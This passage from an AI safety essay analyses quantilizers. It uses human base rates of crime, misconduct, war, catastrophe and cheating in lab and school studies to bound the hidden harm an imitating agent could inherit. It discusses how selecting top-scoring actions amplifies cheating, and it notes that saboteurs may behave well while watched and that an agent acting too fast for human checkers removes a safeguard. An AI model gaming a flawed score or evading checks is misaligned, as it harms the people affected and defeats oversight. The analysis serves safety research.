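The table shows the highest probability of harm that the bound allows, which is the human rate divided by $q$. A bold **1** means that $q$ is too small for the bound to give any information. For each kind of harm, the action is a small step in one row and a shift or a year in another.

| Harm | One action is | Human rate | Ceiling at $q = 0.1$ | Ceiling at $q = 0.001$ | Ceiling at $q = 0.000001$ |
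|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road death (US) | one mile | 1 in 91 million | 1 in 9.1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 91 |
| Road death (US) | one year, 12,000 miles | 1 in 7,600 | 1 in 760 | 1 in 7.6 | **1** |
| Homicide (world) | one waking minute | 1 in 6.9 billion | 1 in 690 million | 1 in 6.9 million | 1 in 6,900 |
| Homicide (world) | one year | 1 in 19,600 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 | **1** |
| Adviser misconduct (US) | one decision, one per case | 1 in 830,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 830 | **1** |
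| Adviser misconduct (US) | one year | 1 in 170 | 1 in 17 | **1** | **1** |
| Error in a procedural task | one task | 1 in 330 | 1 in 33 | **1** | **1** |
| Error in a procedural task | one shift, 200 tasks | 1 in 2.2 | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| Error that injures someone (invented share) | one task | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 330 | **1** |

If a quantilizer keeps only the top millionth of human actions, its cost bound gives no protection against harms that people cause more often than once in a million actions. These include ordinary slips and most workplace misconduct. The bound still protects against deliberate killing if the actions are small enough.

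The figures are much less exact than they look. Halving the number of decisions an adviser makes per year doubles the rate per decision and every ceiling in that row. An error estimate that is off by a factor of ten, as more than a quarter of Kirwan's were, puts the ceilings in its row off by the same factor. The inexperienced operator in the HEART example had an error probability of 0.11, so the bound already gives no information at $q = 0.1$.

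Some harms are also larger than others, so a cost measured in dollars can exceed the ceiling of 1. Egan and colleagues found a median settlement of $40,000 for adviser misconduct but a mean of about $550,000, so a few cases account for most of the money. Settlements cost the industry almost half a billion dollars a year, which is a little under $700 per adviser, or about 14 cents per decision. With that baseline, the bound allows an expected cost of about $140 per decision at $q = 0.001$ and about $140,000 at $q = 0.000001$.

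### A few people commit much of the crime

All these rates are averages, and the average for crime describes almost nobody, because convictions for violent crime are concentrated in a small group. *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime* (Falk, Wallinius and colleagues, 2013) used linked Swedish registers to follow 2.39 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980. Between 1973 and 2004, courts convicted 3.9% of them of at least one violent crime. People with three or more such convictions made up 1.0% of the population and accounted for 63.2% of the convictions. Within this group, 2,812 people, about one in 850 of the population, averaged 16.5 convictions each.

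Further violence also became more likely with each conviction. Among people with one conviction, 44% received another, compared with 59% of those with two and 68% of those with three. After 11 convictions, the figure was about 90%.

These figures count only convictions, and Falk and colleagues acknowledge that many crimes never lead to one. They also left out sexual offences and people born abroad, and they warn that offending may be less concentrated in more violent societies. Even so, if violence were spread evenly across people, it would take a very large bias to make it look this concentrated.

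Concentration matters for a quantilizer because the top fraction of actions could all come from the same few people. Suppose the base distribution contains the actions of the whole Swedish population in equal shares, and $q$ is about 0.01. If the score favored people with three or more convictions, for example because it rewarded boldness, the agent could sample only from them. Their actions would make up 1.02% of the distribution but include 63.2% of the violence, so the agent's expected violence would be 62 times that of the population. This could happen even if the score didn't reward violence, as long as it rewarded something else that violent people do more often.

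Quantilizing the actions of one randomly chosen person, instead of everyone's pooled actions, can limit the risk of harm. Consider a hypothetical workforce in which 1% of employees would sabotage a system in one action out of 10,000, and the rest never would. The average rate is one in a million. If designers pool everyone's actions and set $q$ to 0.000001, the bound allows a 100% chance of sabotage, because the top millionth of actions could all be sabotage. If they instead pick one employee at random and quantilize only that person's actions, the chance of sabotage is at most 1%, because the other 99% of employees never commit it.

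The advantage appears only at very small $q$. At $q = 0.001$, both methods allow the same one chance in 1,000. The designers also pick one person only once, so if they pick a saboteur, every later action comes from that saboteur.

They could avoid the gamble by choosing someone they know to be honest, but a clean record is weaker evidence of honesty than it sounds. In the Swedish data, 93,642 people accounted for 234,383 convictions, so 40% of the convictions were first convictions. A rule that excluded everyone with a prior conviction would have missed all of these, cutting the rate of convictions by a factor of 2.5.

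For fraud, a record helps even less. Only 4% of the cases in the ACFE report involved someone with a prior fraud conviction (ASIS International, 2026), though employers had presumably already turned away some known offenders. Financial advisers fall in between. About 7% have a record of misconduct, and they are roughly five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so excluding them would remove about a third of it. When quantilizing can multiply harm by 1,000, a reduction of a third or even 60% hardly matters. A colleague of 20 years may know much more about a person than any record shows, but nobody has measured how much safer that knowledge makes the choice.

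Designers have even less basis for selecting people who avoid accidents. Egan and colleagues contrast financial advisers with doctors, who face malpractice claims at a similar rate of about 1% a year. More than half of US physicians eventually face a claim, which suggests that claims depend heavily on chance. Replacing the whole profession with one well-chosen doctor might remove most of the deliberate harm but leave most of the mistakes.

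### Harm per act in the job itself

The homicide rate per waking minute makes people look almost perfectly safe, but one could object that this is only because most human acts have little power to harm. People spend most of their waking minutes on activities such as eating, typing or watching television, which give them almost no opportunity to kill anyone. An AI agent that approves drug orders or moves money will spend all its time on acts that can do damage, so the relevant rate is the harm per act in that job.

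Averaging US road deaths over all waking minutes gives a rate about 18 times lower than the rate per minute of driving. US vehicles cover about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or roughly 9,800 miles for each of the country's 340 million residents. Driving that far at 30 miles an hour would take 5.6% of a person's waking time. The cost bound for an agent that drives all day therefore needs to use the higher rate.

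Misconduct rates also vary widely between jobs. Egan and colleagues cite a corruption rate of less than 0.01% a year among public employees, which is at most a sixtieth of the misconduct rate among financial advisers. Some of that gap may arise because advisers' misconduct is easier to detect, since a client who loses money has a reason to complain and someone who pays a bribe does not. Even so, an average over all employees would not be a safe substitute for the rate in either job.

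The objection is right about which rate to use, but it goes too far if it implies that people are harmless only when they lack power. A driver in a busy town passes someone every few seconds and could kill almost any of them by turning the wheel. Yet Americans drive 91 million miles for each traffic death, including deaths partly caused by alcohol, fatigue and ice. Lack of power can't explain a rate that low, so it must be due mostly to skill, restraint and well-designed roads.

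That is good evidence for using human behavior as a baseline in jobs where people already have dangerous powers and someone counts the results, but it does not justify a small $q$. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ drove a taxi 45,000 miles a year, choosing its actions one mile at a time, the bound would allow it to kill someone about every two years.

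## Rare catastrophes and what a clean record can show

Road deaths happen one or a few at a time, so a year of national records gives a fairly steady rate. But a country can have decades of peace and then lose millions of people to war in five years, and an average taken over the peaceful decades misses nearly all of those deaths.

The base cost $k$ has to include such events in proportion to their severity. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million people adds as much to $k$ as one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person. So rare harms could make up most of the base cost even if nobody has seen one for years.

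### How one war can outweigh the rest

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, tried to count every death that people deliberately caused between about 1820 and 1950. As Hayes explains in *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, Richardson put murders and wars in the same catalogue, partly to provoke readers who condemned murder but admired war. When we measure a quantilizer's hidden cost, we should also count each death equally, whatever people call the act that caused it.

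Richardson thought that the sizes of wars followed a power law, in which the probability that a war kills $x$ people is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that huge events are rare but not astronomically rare. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested this idea on the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. A power law with $\alpha = 1.53$ fits well for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

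With an exponent that low, the chance that a war reaches size $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-(\alpha - 1)}$, or $x^{-0.53}$, so wars ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step below it, and the average death toll per war would be infinite if the curve had no upper limit.

The actual data show the same effect. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports 16.6 million battle deaths for the Second World War and 7,900 for the median war. To simplify, suppose the other 94 wars had each killed 7,900 people. The average across all 95 wars would be about 183,000, and someone who had studied only the 94 smaller wars would have underestimated it by a factor of 23.

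Terrorism also has a heavy tail, but a thinner one. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and found an exponent of 2.4. Attacks ten times as large are then about 25 times as rare, so small attacks account for more of the expected deaths than large ones. Clauset and Woodard also removed the attacks of September 11, 2001 from the data, fitted several curves to the rest, and estimated that the chance of at least one attack of that size had been 11–35%, although September 11 killed nearly six times as many people as the next-largest attack.

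Forecasts are much less certain. The estimated chance of another attack that large between 2012 and 2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the curve used and how many attacks people expected. The published comment *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) highlighted this range.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a broader set of events than Clauset. It has 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and it includes civilian deaths, civil wars and the victims of dictators such as Stalin and Mao. They scaled each death toll to a world of 7.2 billion people. The best-fitting curve again implied an infinite average, which is impossible, because a war cannot kill more people than there are. So they stretched the scale. With $L$ as the smallest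 toll considered and $H$ as the world population, they replaced each toll $Y$ with

$$\varphi(Y) = L - H \log\left(\frac{H - Y}{H - L}\right).$$

This hardly changes tolls far below $H$ but moves $H$ itself to infinity, so standard methods for heavy tails apply. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the stretched tolls and converted it back to get a finite average. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on the scaled measure, the historical average is 17.7 million, while the curve's average is 36.9 million. With a cutoff of 50,000, the curve's average is almost three times the historical one.

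The extra deaths come from conflicts larger than any on record. The worst recorded conflict killed about 19% of humanity. With no data on larger ones, estimates of their odds depend heavily on which curve is fitted. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an online analysis, reports that fitting 111 types of curve to past deaths from war and terrorism gave astronomically low odds of extinction. Yet extending Clauset's power law to 8 billion battle deaths, which Clauset does not do, would give one such war about every 6,000 years.

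Even without extrapolating beyond the largest known war, the rare part of the base cost is comparable to the everyday part. Under Clauset's model, a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War occurs about once every 161 years and has a 43% chance of occurring in any given century. Cirillo and Taleb put that war's total toll, including civilians, at 73 million. Over 161 years, this averages about 450,000 deaths a year, or 5.5 per 100,000 people alive today, compared with a world homicide rate of 5.1 per 100,000. If the next such war killed the same share of humanity as the last one, about 3.2%, the average would be 20 per 100,000, nearly four times the homicide rate. Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* makes a similar point, that wars and atrocities account for far more violent deaths than most other kinds of violence.

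This cost depends on whose behavior the base distribution describes. A pharmacist's drug orders carry almost none of it, but the decisions of ministers and generals carry a great deal. An agent that imitated their advisers would therefore have a much higher base cost than we would estimate from any table of everyday harms.

### Whether large wars have become rarer

No war since 1945 has come close to the scale of the Second World War, and many scholars think this "long peace" reflects a real change. If so, the older figures make people seem more dangerous than they are now.

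Clauset doubts that the data can yet show that large wars have become less common. Ten large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began from 1914 to 1939, but only five began from 1940 to 2003. To see how unusual this later period, known as the long peace, was, Clauset simulated histories that kept the dates of all 95 wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. In 62% of the simulations, at least one stretch as long as the long peace had five or fewer large wars. The long peace would have to last about another century to be statistically significant.

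Cirillo and Taleb found no trend either. Conflicts with at least 5 million deaths have come about 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one is weak evidence of a decline. A blog post, *No peace in our time?*, objects that a growing population should make large conflicts more frequent if people stay equally violent. The expected intervals would then be shorter today, which makes the quiet since 1945 stronger evidence of a decline. The post concedes that this doesn't prove the decline is real, only that Cirillo and Taleb have not disproved it.

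The best case for a decline uses different data. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, points out that Clauset's list omits many 19th-century wars because Britain and France did not recognize one side as a state. The list contains no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the colonial era look peaceful. The paper uses a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. At the pre-1950 rate, about 82 wars would have started between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had not changed, the chance of a count that low would have been less than 1 in 10,000. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, by Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), had also found a change around 1950, and another around 1910.

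Both sides could be right, because the evidence for a decline is strong when wars of all sizes are counted together but weak for the largest wars. Above about 30,000 deaths, Spagat and colleagues call the evidence ambiguous, and on some measures it points against a decline. There have been too few large wars to detect a moderate change. Since large wars account for most of the expected deaths, a fall in the number of small ones barely lowers the base cost, and designers would be unwise to assume a lower base cost because of the long peace.

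### Catastrophes since 1500

Wars are only one way to lose a large part of humanity. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor. The essay also appeared as *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade. There have been 11 since 1500, or about 2% a year:

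| Cause | Events | Number | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | First World War, Second World War | 2 | 0.4% |
| Famine | Deccan (1630–32), Bengal (1769–73), Chalisa (1783–84), Doji bara (1789–93), India, China, Brazil and elsewhere (1876–79), east-central China (1907–11) | 6 | 1.1% |
| Epidemic | Mexican smallpox (1519–20), cocoliztli (1545–48), influenza (1918–20) | 3 | 0.6% |

Only the two wars plainly resulted from human decisions to kill. Designers who took the full 2% as the human rate would overstate it, but the 0.4% for the wars alone is probably too low because, as Steinhardt notes, bad government helped cause many famines. Counting all six famines as human-caused would raise the rate to about 1.5% a year.

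The ten-year limit also leaves out slow harms. Steinhardt's longer list, of 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity over any period, includes six cases of forced labor. Those deaths came largely from many people doing daily work that their society treated as normal. An agent that sampled behavior from such a society would have found the harm in common actions rather than rare ones.

Steinhardt found that events ten times as deadly are about ten times as rare, which gives a 0.2% yearly chance of an event killing a tenth of humanity. This is an extrapolation, because none of the 11 events killed more than 3.1%. Only two events on the full list killed more than 10%, and both were plagues, in the sixth and fourteenth centuries. The counts also depend on who kept records, and Steinhardt suspects that this explains much of the apparent rise between 1850 and 1950.

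### What a million clean demonstrations prove

Designers have no recorded events to count for most of the catastrophes they worry about, but they can still use that absence to work out how high the catastrophe probability $p$ could be.

Suppose people perform a task $n$ times, each time with the same independent chance $p$ of disaster. The chance of no disaster at all is $(1 - p)^n$. If $p$ were high, a long clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

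$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1 - p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1 - p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million clean demonstrations, the upper limit on $p$ is 3 in a million. For a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$, the upper limit on the chance of disaster is 1,000 times as high, or 0.3% per action. The true chance could be zero, but a million clean demonstrations cannot show that it is below 0.3%.

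The same rule tells designers how large a record they need. To show that the quantilizer's risk is at most a tolerance $t$, they need

$$n \approx \frac{3}{q\,t}$$

clean demonstrations. With a tolerance of one in a million per action, that is 300 million demonstrations at $q = 0.01$ and 3 billion at $q = 0.001$. Watching people perform a task will almost never provide that many. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the same problem for testing AI systems, where even billions of samples may contain no catastrophe although the risk is real. The center, a research nonprofit, hopes to estimate such risks from a network's internal structure, but designers have no comparable way to inspect people.

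Independence is a strong assumption too. If a few people cause most of the harm, as with violent crime, a million demonstrations by 1,000 people are closer to 1,000 trials than to a million. Suppose a saboteur would spoil one action in ten, and each person gives 1,000 demonstrations. A clean record then shows that none of the 1,000 was a saboteur, but up to 0.3% of the wider population could be. Sabotage could then be as frequent as 3 in 10,000 actions, and the ceiling at $q = 0.001$ would be 30% instead of 0.3%. Saboteurs may also behave well while someone is watching, in which case even 30% would be too low.

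### Everyone who has ever lived

Humanity has a much longer clean record. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, and none of them has ended civilization. If each life is one trial, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the chance that a single life ends civilization at about one in 39 billion. Even an agent that quantilized whole human lives at $q = 0.001$ would have at most a 1-in-39-million chance of ending civilization.

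That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the harm would be so severe. One chance in 39 billion of killing all 8.2 billion people alive is an expected 0.21 deaths per life. At today's homicide rate, a person commits an average of 0.0036 killings over 70 years. So the clean record is consistent with rare catastrophes adding about 60 times as much to the base cost as all homicide does. Their actual contribution may well be far smaller, but the record can't show whether it is.

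There is also good reason to doubt that 117 billion is the right number of trials. A medieval farmer could not have ended civilization by trying, so the farmer's clean record is no evidence of what people do when they can. Suppose, to invent a figure, that 200 people have ever had the authority to start a nuclear war. Their clean record gives an upper limit of 1.5% per person. For an agent with such powers, the bound at $q = 0.01$ is already 150%, which gives no information.

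Counting days instead of people reduces the limit, but only if the danger lies in bad days that could happen to anyone. If each of those 200 people held the authority for five years, they had about 365,000 days between them, and the limit is about one in 120,000 per day. But if the danger comes from having a bad leader, the sample is still only 200 people, however long each of them served.

A better reply is that most agents should not have such powers in the first place. If an agent can do no more than a farmer could, the farmer's record is the right one to use. The clean record is therefore useful almost exclusively to designers who keep an agent's powers ordinary.

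New technology makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety, even for people with ordinary powers, because those powers grow. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a war today could reach everyone. But Steinhardt points out that people have invented a great many technologies and none has yet caused a catastrophe of the size on the list, so new technology alone is a weak reason to expect one. Clauset's results point the same way. The pattern of wars has stayed about the same since 1823 despite great changes in weapons, states and populations, though Clauset has no explanation for this.

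Steinhardt doesn't extend this reassurance to every danger. Engineered germs can copy themselves as natural epidemics do, and nuclear weapons make the worst wars worse. For dangers like these, it is safer to count only the years in which the means have existed. About 80 years without a nuclear war put the upper limit on the chance of one at just under 4% a year, which is too high to be reassuring. For even newer dangers, there may be no usable number. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, makes this point about regulation, where the odds of unprecedented disasters are often impossible to estimate.

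One objection to relying on the clean record is that if someone had wiped out humanity in 1700, no one would be here to observe it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that we therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of disasters that would leave no observers. The paper is about asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but its argument applies equally to disasters that people cause.

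Imagine 1,000 dangerous worlds in which humanity has had a 90% chance of destroying itself by now, and 1,000 safe worlds in which the chance has been 1%. Everyone alive today in either kind of world sees a clean record, so the record seems to give them no evidence about which kind they live in.

But only about 100 of the dangerous worlds still have people in them, compared with 990 of the safe ones. Someone who knows only that they live in one of the surviving worlds should put the odds that it is safe at about ten to one. On this view, our existence is evidence that our world is safe. This reasoning is disputed because there is only one actual world, and some philosophers think we must take our own existence as given before we weigh anything else. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the claim that the shadow biases estimates from history.

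Designers can partly avoid the dispute by looking at smaller disasters, because the shadow hides only events that leave no survivors. If individuals often came close to ending civilization, we would expect to find many cases where one person killed a tenth or a hundredth of humanity. There are none, unless we hold individual leaders responsible for the world wars. This gives us some reason to think that the hidden part of the distribution is small.

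### Accident, intent and escalation

Catastrophes may be rare because they are hard to cause. The Alignment Research Center writes that catastrophic actions are "highly complex", so an AI system could not take one at random. In one of its illustrations, a disaster requires 20 features to be active at once, each with a probability of one in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is $10^{-40}$.

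The point also seems to hold for people. Someone doing an everyday task, such as cooking dinner, will not make a plague by accident. If every catastrophe were like this, a quantilizer with even the smallest $q$ anyone has proposed would be safe from accidental ones.

The 20 conditions are no longer independent when a person wants the disaster, because that person will try to bring about all of them. If one person in a million wanted it, and one in a thousand of those succeeded, the chance per person would be one in a billion, which is $10^{31}$ times the accidental figure. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends almost entirely on how many people would try to cause it and how many of them could.

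The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that some people would cause mass destruction if they could. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from a few common materials, and concludes that cities would not survive for long. He reasons that among billions of people, a few would use the weapon out of hatred, delusion or ideology, even if it killed them. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres supports this with real cases, including apocalyptic believers, extreme environmentalists and school shooters who wrote that they wanted to kill everyone.

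Many such statements were surely fantasy, but the terrorism data suggest that the will to kill strangers is far more common than the ability to kill large numbers of them. Of 13,274 deadly attacks, only one killed more than about 500 people. Many of the attackers did not want mass casualties, but some did and failed to cause them.

So the Alignment Research Center and Bostrom can both be right. People don't commit mass murder by accident, and the few who want to mostly lack the means. An agent with unusual powers would have the means. Suppose that one person in 10 million would end civilization if they could (an invented figure). That would be about 820 people alive today, and the record would still be as clean as it is now. If designers pooled what everyone would do with those powers, the upper bound on the quantilizer's chance of ending civilization would be one in 10,000 at $q = 0.001$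 and 10% at $q = 0.000001$. Quantilizing a single randomly chosen person's actions would again be safer, with a bound of one in 10 million.

Neither accident nor a wish to destroy explains the world wars very well. Clauset and colleagues studied yearly deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars generally became large by escalating. Deaths could grow tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next and were about equally likely to fall by as much. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating further.

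In wars of this kind, each step makes the next more likely, and the people who take it may think it reasonable, so nobody has to get 20 unlikely things right. An agent that imitated a government's military decisions could therefore sample a first step toward catastrophe quite often, since nobody can tell at that point which wars will grow.

### Errors that institutions catch

Other people often stop an error from becoming a catastrophe. On November 9, 1979, data simulating a Soviet missile attack got into the live warning system at the headquarters of North American air defense in Colorado. Screens there and at the Pentagon showed what looked like a massive attack. Fighter jets and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radar stations directly, found no missiles and called off the alert.

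In 1979, someone made an error that could have started a nuclear war. It did no lasting harm because the procedure required others to check before acting. The absence of a nuclear war that year therefore doesn't show that the people involved made no dangerous mistakes.

This matters for the base cost because designers could easily copy the people without the procedure. Suppose that a false alarm this serious happens once every ten years, and that two independent checks each miss one alarm in 100. A disaster would happen about once in 100,000 years. With one check it would happen once in 1,000 years, and with no checks once in ten. An agent that replaced the checkers as well as the operators, or acted too fast for the checkers to stop it, would have a base cost up to 10,000 times higher before quantilizing multiplied it.

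## Whether the highest-scoring human actions are the harmful ones

The ceilings in the earlier tables assume the worst case, in which every harmful human act ranks among the acts the quantilizer keeps. This assumption is sometimes realistic and sometimes far too pessimistic. A pharmacist's typing slip probably doesn't raise a hospital's score, while a trader's fraud may have put the trader at the top of the ranking. Even if people committed the two equally often, a quantilizer would make the fraud more common and leave the slips about as common as before.

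### From no amplification to the full multiplier

Quantilizing multiplies the expected hidden cost by the actual amplification, $A = s/q$, where $s$ is the share of the base cost that comes from the kept actions. $A$ can be anywhere from 0 to $1/q$.

Suppose one human act in 10,000 is harmful. The table shows how the quantilizer's chance of a harmful act depends on where those acts rank.

| Where the harmful acts rank | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.01$ | $q = 0.001$ |
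|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the whole ranking | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Evenly within the top 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| All at the very top | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| All in the bottom half | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third row matches the ceiling at every $q$ shown. In the second row, the risk stops growing at $q = 0.01$, because every smaller slice of the top 1% still has one harmful act for every 99 harmless ones. In general, $A$ cannot exceed the cost of the worst kept action divided by the average cost of all actions, however small $q$ is.

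An online discussion of quantilizers includes two sketches that plot each action's hidden cost against its score. In the first, most actions form a large cluster with modest scores and low costs. A thinner tail of actions scores better and still has low costs, and beyond it a much thinner tail has very high scores and very high costs. A quantilizer can do well here only with the right $q$. If $q$ is too large, it mostly picks mediocre actions, and if $q$ is too small, it picks only from the high-cost tail.

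In the second sketch, only harmful actions get a high score. No choice of $q$ will then give a good result, because the designers' score is flawed.

To find out which sketch describes people, researchers need to know both how well people scored and whether they cheated. People hide their cheating, so the best studies infer it from the statistics of whole groups.

### Lying about the roll of a die

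In *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008), students in Zurich rolled a die in private and reported the number. Each student received that many Swiss francs, except that a six paid nothing. The instructions encouraged students to roll several times, although only the first roll counted. The experimenters couldn't tell who had lied, but they knew that each payoff should come up in about one report out of six if everyone was honest.

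Among 389 first-time participants, all students, 6.4% reported the roll that paid nothing and 35% reported the roll that paid five francs, the maximum. Another 27% reported four francs, so some students apparently lied but didn't claim the top payoff. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimate that up to 39% of the students were honest whatever they rolled and that at most 22% would always have claimed the maximum.

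Honest rolls can account for at most 16.7 of the 35 percentage points of five-franc reports, so at least 52% of those reports were false. Across all the students, at least 29% of reports must have been false. A quantilizer that drew from these reports, ranked them by payoff and kept the top 35% would therefore give a false report about 1.8 times as often as the students did. Keeping the top 35% can raise that frequency by a factor of at most 2.9. The factor would be smaller than 1.8 if more of the lower reports were also false.

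Shrinking $q$ further would change little, because the top reports are all the same. At $q = 0.01$ the ceiling is 100, but an agent that breaks ties at random would still lie about 52% of the time, and a harm that is already this common has little room to grow.

A commenter in another online discussion proposed keeping the actions between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of the top tenth. The ceiling would still be 10, because the band also contains a tenth of the base distribution, but the agent would avoid the very highest-scoring actions. Someone replied that the lower band would probably contain bad actions too. The students' reports support this reply. At least 39% of the four-franc reports were false, so skipping the top would have helped only a little.

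People in these experiments still behaved far better than a maximizer. In a version with no die, where 34 students chose their own payment, 85% took the full five francs. An unenforceable instruction to report a die roll truthfully cut that share to 35%. But this restraint weakened among the 111 students who took part a second time. The share reporting five francs rose from 32% to 52%, so at least 68% of the five-franc reports in the second round were false.

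Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 429 such experiments, which had more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the possible gain from a few cents to $50 made no difference. Neither did making many reports within one experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the second-time results from Zurich.

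Some of these experiments asked people to report many coin flips in a row, and fewer than one person in 20 claimed to win every time. That sounds reassuring, but those few people are exactly the ones a score based on wins would select. Suppose that 4% of people always claim a win and everyone else is honest (a simplification, since many people exaggerate a little):

| Number of flips | Share of people who report only wins | Share of those people who always claim wins |
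|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 8% |
| 5 | 7% | 57% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 98% |

With ten flips, a quantilizer that kept only the perfect records would imitate cheats almost every time. Each added flip halves the chance of an honest perfect record but doesn't affect the cheats' chances. Since all the determined cheats have perfect records, amplification equals the ceiling in every row, at about 24 in the last one. A task is therefore a bad one to select on if people can fake a perfect result but can hardly ever achieve one honestly.

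Liars don't always get the highest scores, though. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig analyzed 558 experiments of four kinds in *The Truth About Lies*. They estimated that 52% of people lied in die-roll tasks and 30% in coin-flip tasks. In a third kind, people searched grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten and then reported how many grids they had solved. About 48% of them overstated the number, but across such experiments people claimed only about 17% of the grids they had not solved. An honest person who solved most of the grids could easily outscore a typical liar.

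The exact percentages deserve little weight. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the research blog Data Colada, showed that the die-roll estimate depends only on how many people reported the worst outcome, which can be about four people in a small experiment. It also argued that such averages mostly reflect which experiments researchers happened to run. One study that offered people a chocolate for reporting the winning side of a coin counted 48 times in the coin-flip average, and counting it once would have raised that average from 30% to 35%. Another included study tested 12 Franciscan nuns, who showed no sign of lying for gain.

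The meta-analysts corrected some errors and got 50% for die rolls and 30% for coin flips. These figures are still large enough that designers should expect many small lies in ordinary people's behavior. But the stakes were low and the losses usually fell on a research budget, so the experiments are much weaker evidence of what people will do to keep a job or make a fortune.

### Teachers who altered their students' answers

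A study of Chicago schools comes closer to the situation quantilizers are meant for, because the school system could not measure its goal directly and used test scores instead. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who raised their students' scores by cheating, for example by filling in correct answers on the answer sheets. They had more than 700,000 student records, with every answer that students in grades 3 to 7 gave on a standardized multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

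Jacob and Levitt's method combines two signs of cheating. One is a class whose scores jump in one year and then rise unusually little or fall in the next, when the students have new teachers and the false gain disappears. The other is a strange pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many students, or students who miss easy questions and get hard ones right. The two signs were nearly unrelated in most classes, but large jumps followed by falls were much more common among the classes with the strangest answers. They attribute the excess to cheating.

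By this count, cheating took place in 1.1% to 2.1% of classes on any one test, and in 3.4% to 5.6% of classes on at least one of the four tests given each year, depending on how extreme both signs had to be. The true rates are probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to simulate a cheat correcting three answers for a quarter of the class, the method caught only 4% of cases. It produced few false positives, flagging only 2% of simulated classes in which good teaching helped half the students get six more questions right.

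The results also give a rough measure of amplification. With the loosest cutoff for strange answers, about 1.8% of all classes both cheated on a given test and ranked in the top 5% for a jump followed by a fall. Cheating classes therefore made up about 36% of that top 5%, compared with 2.1% of all classes. This is about a 17-fold increase, close to the maximum of 20.

That factor is surely too high for a quantilizer that ranks classes by this year's scores. The ranking used here also counts the following year's fall in scores, which honest classes are less likely to show. The method also detects only cheats who caused large swings, so the 2.1% excludes cheats with ordinary scores. If the true rate were three times as high and all the missing cheats ranked outside the top 5%, the factor would be about 6.

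A simple model shows what ranking by the reported gain alone might do. In an invented school district, 2% of classes cheat. Honest gains follow a bell curve, and cheating adds two standard deviations to a class's gain:

| Classes kept | Share that cheated | Actual amplification | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Top 10% | 15% | 7 | 10 |
| Top 1% | 55% | 27 | 100 |
| Top 0.1% | 89% | 45 | 1,000 |

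In this model, cheats take over the top of the ranking well before the ceiling becomes meaningless. This result assumes that cheating can raise a class's reported gains more than good teaching can. If a few teachers were so good that their classes gained more than any cheat claimed, the share of cheats would eventually fall as $q$ shrank. At small $q$, the share of cheats therefore depends on whether cheating or honest success produces the largest gains.

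The Chicago school system let Jacob and Levitt examine this directly. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how specially trained staff retested about 120 classes under close control in spring 2002, a few weeks after the regular test. Jacob and Levitt had picked some classes because they suspected cheating, some because the gains were large but the answers looked normal, and some at random. The next table uses figures from their later paper to show the average gain since the previous spring, in the test's own units.

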